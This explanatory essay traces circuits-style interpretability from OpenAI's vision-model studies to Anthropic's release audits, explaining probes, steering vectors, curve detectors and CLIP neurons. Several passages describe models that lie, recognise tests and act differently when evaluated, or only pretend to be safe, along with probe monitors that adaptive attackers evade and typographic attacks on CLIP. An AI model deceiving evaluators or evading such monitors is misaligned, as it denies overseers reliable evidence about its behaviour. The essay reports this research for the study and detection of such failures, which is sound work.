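# Circuits-style interpretability, from OpenAI's vision models to Anthropic's release audits

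## What is circuits-style interpretability, and what would it mean for it to inform a release decision?

Circuits-style interpretability studies neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, by working out what their internal parts compute and how those parts connect. The aim is to recover the algorithm that a network has learned. A team at OpenAI set out the method in March 2020 in a study of an image classifier. The safety assessment that Anthropic published for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the company's first to use tools from this field. The field is usually called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as research into the mechanisms that let a network generalise, or handle inputs it never met in training.

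### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network does its work through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, holds one number at a time. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. The number a neuron produces for a given input is called its activation, a word also used for the whole list of numbers a layer produces. Each link between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next has a weight, which is a number fixed by training. Activity in the earlier neuron pushes the later neuron's activation up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative.

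Imagine an image classifier shrunk to three neurons. One input neuron is active when a picture contains wheels, another when it contains fur, and they feed a single output neuron through weights of 1.5 and −2. The output neuron multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. It then applies a rule named ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. A photo of a parked car might give 0.8 for wheels and 0.1 for fur:

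1.5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0, so the output is 1.0.

A photo of a dog in a pram might give 0.4 for wheels and 0.9 for fur:

1.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.2, so the output is 0.

The output neuron behaves like a crude car detector, and the weights show why. Wheels count for a car and fur counts against. (Real networks usually add a constant, the bias, before the ReLU. Here it is zero.)

This is a miniature circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the method, defines a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. The circuits it studied often had fewer than a dozen features. Researchers can test an account of a circuit by changing the network. If the weight of −2 keeps dogs out of the car category, then setting it to zero and running the pram photo again should raise the output from 0 to 0.6. If the output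 doesn't rise that way, the account is wrong.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the toy network, wheels and fur each have their own neuron, but a network doesn't have to give every feature its own neuron. Olah and colleagues therefore treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the two input activations are the coordinates of a point, wheels are the horizontal direction, (1, 0), and fur is the vertical one, (0, 1). If grass in a picture raises both activations in the proportion 3 to 4, its direction is (0.6, 0.8), even though no single neuron is devoted to it. A picture of only grass, with activations of 0.3 and 0.4, scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 along that direction.

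Connections can be calculated for directions as well as for neurons. The effective weight from grass to the car neuron is 1.5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.7, so grass counts slightly against a car. A real layer can have thousands of neurons, and nobody has a list of its directions in advance, so much of the field's work goes into finding them. The 2020 essay presented the idea that features are the basic units of neural networks as a deliberately speculative claim.

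### Probes and steering vectors

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability methods into reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, which includes circuits work, researchers break the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as lying, and search the network for something that matches it. Probes and steering vectors, two of the simplest tools in the field, usually belong with the concept-based methods, and neither requires tracing a circuit.

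A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. In its plainest form it is a single formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into one between 0 and 1. When z is 0 the probability is 0.5, when z is 2 it is about 0.88, and when z is −2 it is about 0.12. To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples whose answers they know, record h for each, and adjust w and b, without changing the model, until p is high for the positive examples and low for the rest.

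*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. It studies two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer and can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it began writing its reasoning, and trained probes on them to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

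A score like that shows that a weighted sum of the activations can pick up the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also fail on other kinds of examples. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained lie-detecting probes on one collection of honest and deceptive answers and tested them on others. One plain probe scored 0.84 when the lies came from a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false about itself. When the model was denying that it knew how to do something hazardous, the same probe scored 0.13, far worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the truthful answers as the deceptive ones. The team also trained a new probe on answers of this second kind, after asking the model a follow-up question, and it scored 0.95. So the activations could separate lies from truths there too, but the original probe had learned the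 wrong direction for doing so.

A steering vector works on the same activations but changes them while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction, and α sets how far to move the activation along it. A negative α moves it the opposite way. To find v, researchers often run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the property and one that does not, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), v would be (0.8, −0.4), and steering an activation of (0.5, 0.5) with α = 0.5 would move it to (0.9, 0.3). The same v can serve as the w of a simple probe.

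*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) built its prompt sets from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, so nearly everything else cancelled out in the subtraction. One vector represented sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model praised the plan with the vector added and objected on health grounds with it subtracted. Text quality fell at larger values of α, which limits how strongly the vectors can be applied.

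Steering provides the causal evidence that a probe lacks. When Esakkiraja and colleagues added their tool-calling direction to one model at the strongest setting, the model called a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise would not have. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of these decisions. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it set the volume to 100. The experiment shows that the direction affects the choice, but not how the network makes that choice, which a circuit is meant to explain.

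### Looking inside and testing from outside

Probes, steering vectors and circuits are all white-box methods, because they need access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. A model's written reasoning is an output, so reading it is a black-box method, even though it can feel like looking inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access broadly, to include the weights, the activations, the gradients (measures of how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. It also defines outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

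They argue against relying on black-box tests partly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model. Testers must guess which inputs matter, and standard test sets miss some failures, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

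*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, because black-box tests examine the system people will actually use, whatever its inner workings, and so their results are faithful to its behaviour in practice. One can accept both positions, since a minimum need not be enough. But the results are faithful only if the model behaves the same under test as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test. Its outputs alone may not show whether it has recognised one, because a model can register that a situation is artificial without writing so.

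### Cards, audits and decisions

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes its contents as evaluations of capabilities and safety, together with the reasoning behind the release. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can fulfil these duties, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen.

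A pre-deployment audit is a search for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in a model before its release, and part of the card is based on it. Outside bodies do some of the auditing, but the developer's own staff, who already have white-box access, do most of it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the release decision mainly as a choice of safeguards. The company tested whether the model could give dangerous help with weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. It could not clearly rule out the risks that call for a set of protections it names AI Safety Level 3, so it released the model with those protections as a precaution. The card's account of that process does not mention interpretability, which appears much later, in the assessment of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

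So a finding about a model's internals can appear in a release document without having moved the release. It helps to separate five degrees of practical use:

1. A result on a production-size model. Researchers find a feature or trace a circuit in a model as large as those that companies sell, where earlier work had used small ones. Nobody outside the research team has to act on it.
2. A result printed in a system card. The finding joins the public record of a release, though the release might have gone ahead in exactly the same way without it.
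3. A result that changes how a safety test is read. Suppose a model passes a test of honesty, and then passes less often once researchers suppress a direction that stands for "this is a test". The original score has not changed, but evaluators now have reason to trust it less. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this degree.
4. A result that changes training or a release. The developer drops a set of training data, retrains the model, adds a safeguard or delays the launch because of what the internals showed. This is what "informing a release decision" means in the strict sense. It is also the hardest degree to establish from outside, since it depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.
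5. A tool that runs on live traffic. The method works on real users' requests after release, hour by hour, and no researcher needs to look at each case.

A method does not have to follow this order. A probe can be used on live traffic without having played any part in the decision to release the model, and this has happened at Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings guided the use of such probes in the public versions of Gemini, Google's language model.

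Low cost was a large part of the probes' appeal. Using a second language model of similar ability to read every conversation could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. In the team's tests, the best probe did about as well as a language model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, which passed only the uncertain cases (about 8% of all cases) to the language model, appeared to make fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Existing probes did badly on very long inputs until the team redesigned them, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

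## What did the OpenAI team find inside vision models?

The circuits method grew out of feature visualization, a technique that makes a picture of whatever activates a chosen neuron most. The computer starts with an image of random noise and works out how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, then repeats the step many times:

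new x = x + η · ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, and η is a small step size. The term ∇a(x) lists, for each pixel, how much a small change would raise or lower the activation. The network's weights stay fixed. Early versions of this method often produced pictures that were hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several ways to constrain the search, known as regularization, which made the pictures clearer.

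The technique helps when ordinary photographs leave the answer open. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, gives the example of a neuron that photographs of dogs' heads activate. It might have responded to snouts alone, or to a kind of fur that only heads have. The picture that maximised its activation combined snout, eyes and fur in something like the layout of a head, which counts against both of those readings. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) explains why such a picture is causal evidence: the process starts from noise, so every pixel that changed did so because the change made the neuron fire more strongly. (A neuron fires when its activation is above zero.)

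Chris Olah, a member of OpenAI's Clarity team, began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons means nothing to someone who doesn't know what either neuron responds to. In a talk, Olah compared an unexplored network to a computer program in which every variable is defined as "???". To reverse engineer it, researchers would have to understand all the neurons and then the weights between them, and neither step would be easy. The team used feature visualizations in place of variable names, because a small picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409".

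### One network, neuron by neuron

The team tried this on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They planned to study its roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. The online journal Distill published the research as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. It described the number of neurons as large but manageable for a group effort, labelled the results early-stage exploratory research, and invited outsiders to join through an open chat channel.

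Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on a single old network partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons had meanings at all. Some had reported neurons for eyes or cars, while others suspected that people had misread those neurons, or that networks relied mostly on texture. The team thought that studying a few cases closely, as a biologist does with a microscope, could settle more than another broad theory. Staying with one network also let them build on earlier work, since knowing the neurons in one layer makes the weights into the next layer readable. Moving to a new network would mean starting again. In the talk, Olah said that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and that fully understanding just one, however much work it took, would change the debate.

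In April 2020 the team publicly released OpenAI Microscope, a tool it had been using in its own work. The website has visualizations of every neuron in several well-known vision models, and each neuron has its own link. OpenAI said Microscope cut the time to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds. If someone claimed that a neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone could look up all three neurons to check.

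### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In*, the first essay in the thread, bases the project on three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits. The essay adds that people can study both features and circuits rigorously. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained on different tasks.

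Olah and colleagues called all three claims deliberately speculative. They saw value in stating a strong view that might be wrong, and pointed to the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken.

The team could test its account of a circuit by editing the network, as it did with the circuit for dogs' heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah reported in the talk that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

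Circuits research could survive if universality mostly failed, but researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them. If universality held in full, they could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model.

### Curve detectors

The team studied curve detectors most closely. Curves are an intermediate case between edges, which almost everyone agreed that networks detect, and heads or cars, which many researchers doubted they detect. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, which makes experiments simple to set up.

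The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, so one might respond to an arch and another to the same arch on its side, and together they cover all orientations. The network developed these detectors while learning to sort photographs into categories, without being trained to find curves.

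Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four based on their responses to images and three on the weights. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured those responses.

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized for a varied set of images. If a neuron responded equally to curves and, say, cats' ears, some of the images should have shown ears. But these images activate the neuron unusually strongly, and it could still behave differently at the weak activations that make up most of its activity.

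For the argument from dataset examples, the team used ordinary ImageNet photographs and one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation. Images that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves. Images that weakly activated it were much more mixed, and far more common. When the team weighted the images by how often each level of activation occurs, most of those labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

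Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. They preferred to weight each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, which is the activation's size multiplied by its frequency. By that measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the total. On its own, that is modest support, since other images account for almost half of the output.

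Some of that remainder did contain curves. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight gives its contribution to the neuron's total. The researchers turned these contributions into pictures and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were clocks, but the same method showed that the contributions came from the curve of the clock's rim.

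For more control, the team rendered synthetic curves and varied their orientation, radius and colour. The best of these raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average (one standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles activated the neurons less than rounded ones. The neurons were not robust, because barely visible changes to a curve moved the activation by several standard deviations.

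For the argument from joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. As its activation fell, the detector for the next orientation became more active, which suggests that the family detects rotated versions of the same thing. The detectors covered orientations unevenly, with two large gaps. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly filled these gaps, and Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features there, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

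### Reading the curve in the weights

The remaining three arguments concern how the network builds the detectors and how it uses them. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on every patch of an image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that each neuron runs hundreds of times on a single picture. A connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, one for each relative position. For the curve detectors in mixed3b, the grid is 5×5.

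Their main inputs are simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. Take an early curve detector and a mixed3b detector that both respond best to an arch. Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights between them lie along the shape of an arch, with small negative weights or zeros around it. A simplified grid, with invented numbers, looks like this:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
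1  0  0  0  1
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
```

Suppose a picture contains an arch, and the early detector activates at 0.5 at each of the seven positions along it. The later neuron receives 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 and fires. A horizontal line across the second row might activate the early detector at only 0.2 in each of the five cells. Three of those cells have a weight of 1, so the later neuron receives 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. In effect, the later neuron adds up evidence for a piece of curve at every point where the full curve should pass.

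Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights along the same path. If one of them had an activation of 0.5 at all seven positions, with weights of −1, it would contribute −3.5, which could keep the later neuron from firing. Cammarata and colleagues found that curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer before, also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, while those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition through the negative weights would help explain this difference.

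The pattern holds across the family, and the grid of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector. If the early detector is slightly out of line with the later one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two align better. The grids are slightly simplified, because the network makes the connection in two stages with a ReLU between them, and the team multiplied the stages together as if it were absent. The team could not explain many of the smaller weights.

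The detectors also feed into next-layer neurons for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, in the way one would expect if this account is right.

The team made its most demanding argument by building a curve detector by hand. The researchers wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers according to their account of the algorithm, without copying the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that on synthetic curves, the hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance for colour and texture. The algorithm the team described is therefore enough to detect simple curves, though the weights it left out evidently contribute to detection too.

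Later research has kept these measurements but questioned the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, returned to the same neurons with Cammarata among the authors. They trained a second network to describe InceptionV1's activations with blocks of several directions, where older methods had used one direction at a time. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a curve rotated through an angle θ, the block's contribution m(θ) traced a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

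m(θ) = Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The lists of numbers aₖ and bₖ set the size and direction of each wave. The k = 1 wave repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The k = 2 wave (18%) repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. The k = 3 wave (12%) repeats every 120 degrees. On this view, each of the ten neurons gives a partial reading of one continuous feature, and the position on the loop gives the curve's orientation. The 2020 team was right about what makes the neurons fire, but if Fel and colleagues are right, a feature can need several directions, and the claim that each feature corresponds to a single direction is too simple.

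### An unexpected feature, and the same features elsewhere

The team also found high-low frequency detectors, fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth or blurred areas on the other. A typical patch shows a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. Nobody on the team had expected these neurons, so they are a better test than curve detectors of whether the researchers found only what they were looking for.

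*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied much the same tests. Feature visualizations and photographs both showed the contrast between high and low frequencies. With synthetic patterns, the researchers varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies, and each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to break the incoming weights into recurring patterns, and found two main groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Each detector combined these two groups in a different spatial arrangement. The detectors seem to help the network find the boundaries between objects, since eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to them take part in boundary detection.

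The article also found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, ResNet and another Inception model, the weights again split into a fine-texture and a coarse-texture group. This is better evidence for universality than the evidence in *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues described as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four architectures and some low-level features in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, but had not shown that the same circuits produced these features.

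It was much less clear whether universality extends beyond simple features in image classifiers. In the talk, Olah mentioned that some models trained to play Atari games seemed mostly to lack features with an obvious meaning. Since then, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has used the same kind of orientation test on curve detectors in vision transformers, which have a very different design from InceptionV1. That widens the range of architectures studied, but curves are still among the simplest things a vision model could learn.

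In a survey of early vision, also part of the thread, the team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into groups such as edges, colour contrasts, small circles and fur. They based the groups on feature visualizations, photographs, and the connections into and out of each neuron. The team wrote whole articles about a few groups but spent only minutes on many of the neurons, and they regarded some groups as merely convenient ways to organize neurons.

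### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In March 2021 the researchers turned to CLIP, a newer OpenAI model that had learned to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that some CLIP neurons respond to a subject in several forms. One fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI said that feature visualization and dataset examples made most of the neurons in one version of CLIP readily interpretable. For some neurons, Cammarata also labelled more than 1,500 images to see how image content changed with the strength of the activation.

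One CLIP neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so the researchers could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding that text to the picture. Handwritten words in a photograph often fooled the model too. OpenAI named these typographic attacks. Other neurons showed harmful associations. A "Middle East" neuron was linked with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

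Safety reviewers would want to catch flaws like these, and the method had revealed them in one of OpenAI's own models. But it could also miss concepts that a model had learned. CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet the team found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons that explained the ability. OpenAI suspected that the information lay in a direction or a more complex shape in the activations. So an inspector who checked the neurons one by one and found none for a concept could not safely conclude that the model lacked it.

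### What the work had not done by 2021

Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. Combined with the survey's count, these figures imply that the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers, where the network recognises objects. Many of the rest were hard to understand because they were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Understanding the neurons was also only the first of Olah's two steps, and the team had traced the weights in detail for just a handful of families.

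The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve detectors to take a week but spent months on them. They replied that they had grasped the basics at first glance, and that Microscope let anyone do the same for other neurons in seconds. But a glance gives much weaker evidence than the seven arguments do, and nobody could have repeated those arguments by hand for thousands of neurons. Olah listed extending the method to very large models as an open problem. Two ideas were to understand circuits in larger groups and to study only the differences between a new network and one that researchers already knew.

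There is no public sign that any of this work changed an OpenAI product. InceptionV1 was not an OpenAI model, and OpenAI presented Microscope as a tool for researchers. The CLIP study came closest to affecting a product. When it appeared, OpenAI said it was still deciding whether and how to release large versions of CLIP, and hoped outside research on the model would help inform its decisions. OpenAI then also published the weights of two versions so that others could study them, including their harmful associations.

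## What moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021, and what stayed behind?

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020, according to Fortune (2026), and then co-founded Anthropic. He had already left when OpenAI published the team's study of CLIP in March 2021. Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss had done most of the Circuits work with him, but none of the six is an author of Anthropic's first paper on circuits, published in December 2021.

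### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI didn't name the colleagues. Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, reported that Olah and Jack Clark had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Others added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, in some cases based on LinkedIn profiles. Olah was the only member of the Circuits team the commenters mentioned.

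Forum comments are weak evidence, but the author list of the December 2021 paper supports them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) applied the circuits approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The paper has 25 authors, all at Anthropic, and OpenAI or the commenters had reported the departure of nine of them. Several of the nine had built OpenAI's language models. Dario Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. So most of the experience Anthropic gained from OpenAI was in training large language models, and its experience of the Circuits project came from Olah.

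It is harder to say where Olah's six colleagues were in 2021. Elhage and colleagues thank Goh, Cammarata and Voss for their support and comments, but this doesn't show where the three worked, since the same list includes Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Jan Leike of OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls starting a project at OpenAI in 2023. Carter eventually moved to Anthropic and wrote as a member of its interpretability team in *Circuits Updates* (2024), but the date of the move is unclear. Several members of the old team were still at OpenAI in 2022. Goh, Petrov, Schubert and Voss may have been among them, but that is a guess for each.

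The old team's articles kept appearing for some months after the split. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists six 2021 articles in the journal Distill that Olah co-wrote. One, *Weight Banding* (2021), came out on 8 April, more than three months after OpenAI's announcement. Olah has said that he did the CLIP research while at OpenAI, so these articles probably came from a backlog of finished work more than from a team working across two companies.

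*Anthropic AI*, a page of Matuschak's research notes, quotes a Financial Times report from May 2021 on the reasons for the split. Two people familiar with it told the newspaper that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. This anonymous account is about the group, and it doesn't explain why Olah left or why any of his colleagues stayed. OpenAI's safety researchers did not all leave together. At the end of 2020, the company's main team for alignment work (making AI systems do what people intend) other than interpretability had seven members. In 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.

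### What Olah brought

The research question moved to Anthropic almost unchanged. Elhage and colleagues wanted to do for language models what the Distill thread had tried to do for vision models, and knew of no comparable project.

Olah also kept his view of what counts as an explanation. He explained it to Rob Wiblin in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Olah wanted to treat interpretability as an empirical science, with claims about a network that experiments could show to be false. Some other researchers wanted a numerical score for how interpretable a model was, and others asked users whether an explanation had helped them.

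The team's careful work on small circuits was partly a reply to sceptics. A colleague whom Olah respected had once told him that all interpretability research was bullshit. Olah hoped the work would answer such doubts and justify funding more of it, though he admitted that researchers were still a long way from a useful analysis of a whole network.

The publishing habits moved as well. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where Anthropic published the paper, lists the Distill series as the original thread. Along with the paper, the team posted exercises, rough video talks and notes on its software. The articles can carry comments and replications by outside researchers, a format that Elhage and colleagues credit to Distill. They also used the site to correct a diagram that a bug in their code had distorted, printing the faulty and corrected versions together and explaining that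 parts of the model worked together more than they had first reported.

But the new thread was less open than the old one. Distill had invited outsiders to propose articles, and if the existing authors disagreed about including one, an uninvolved editor decided. The Transformer Circuits Thread publishes Anthropic's own research. Anyone could look up a neuron of InceptionV1 in OpenAI's Microscope, whereas Anthropic built its equivalent as an internal website, where researchers could see which texts activated a neuron, then edit a text and watch the activations change. Anthropic did release one of its visualization libraries and publish a description of Garcon, the tool its researchers used to access the internals of large models.

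Finally, the leadership moved too. The paper's statement of contributions credits Olah with leading the project, developing its basic ideas and writing the first draft. He also discovered induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. With so few of the old team there, the programme's continuity depended heavily on him.

### New colleagues and new models

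Olah developed the new framework with Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson over about a year of conversations and experiments. None of the three had written for the Distill thread. Elhage discovered neurons that seemed to clear out information the model no longer needed, Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and other components, and Nanda worked on how components combine.

The interpretability team was smaller than the list of 25 authors suggests. Many of the authors outside the team had trained the models, run the computing cluster or commented on drafts. Anthropic had only 17 people and no office when Olah spoke to Wiblin in 2021.

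At Anthropic, the team switched from vision models to language models and began with very small ones. Its first paper, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", examines models with at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Elhage and colleagues say that experiments on large models also shaped their thinking.

Olah's team already had access to the company's models at OpenAI, and he told Wiblin that the CLIP study would have been impossible without it. But at Anthropic, the interpretability researchers worked directly with the people who trained the language models. Elhage built Garcon with help from Brown, McCandlish and Olah. It gave researchers access to the activations and parameters (the numbers set by training, mostly weights) of models of any size. This took special engineering because much ordinary research software stops working on very large models. Olah said the company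 was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, and that researchers had to keep it running themselves because nobody had yet taken the job. He was also looking for a data visualization specialist to help the interpretability team navigate the models.

### Why Anthropic paid for it

In the interview with Wiblin, Olah called Anthropic's big bet on interpretability unusual. He gave three arguments for doing safety research at a company that trains large models. The main one was that safety researchers who relied on other people's models worked, by his estimate, one to three years behind the newest ones. Even inside a company that trained large models, a team without close ties to the training effort might lag by six months to a year.

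The delay matters if large models fail in ways that small ones don't. Olah's example was that some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions even though they demonstrably had the information to answer correctly. Small models were so bad at writing coherently that nobody could observe the problem in them.

Wiblin raised the obvious objection, that a safety company training large models might speed up the race to build them. Olah had a lot of sympathy for it. He thought large models were basically inevitable, and that a new company would add little to the pace if it behaved carefully, for instance by avoiding flashy demonstrations that tempt others to invest. His second argument was addressed to people who think deep learning may be too dangerous to continue. Only strong evidence would bring about a dramatic slowdown, he said, and nobody could gather that evidence without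 working on large models. (The third was that safe AI could do a great deal about problems such as poverty and disease.)

All this is a case for having large models to study, but circuits research also had to cope with their size, and the difference in scale was discouraging. By Olah's estimate, the largest circuit anyone had understood really carefully had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, and a model with 200 billion is four million times the size of that circuit.

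Olah had some ideas for closing the gap. One was to use repeated structure, such as the rotated copies that had made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler to describe. The same saving would still leave a factor of 80,000 in the example above. He also hoped better models would have cleaner features. If they didn't, a society that depended on these models might pay a thousand people to audit them.

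Olah described a range of possible results, without promising a date for any of them. The best was a complete understanding of a powerful model. If that proved too hard, researchers might understand one part of it, such as whether it was manipulating someone, or only catch some problems some of the time. Even this last, modest result would be enough to change a release decision, because it would give developers a chance to start again with a model they would otherwise have trusted.

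Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet". The company hoped that it "may eventually" allow something like a code review, in which auditors would read through a model and either find what was unsafe or give strong guarantees of safety. Researchers who could reliably detect bad behaviour could also warn others not to deploy a model.

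Anthropic most wanted a way to recognise a model that only pretends to be safe. If its other research produced a model that passed even very hard tests, including ones designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the model might be safe or might just be pretending. Anthropic thought that telling the difference was close to impossible with other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Interpretability seemed to be its best bet if achieving safety turned out to be at the harder end of moderately difficult.

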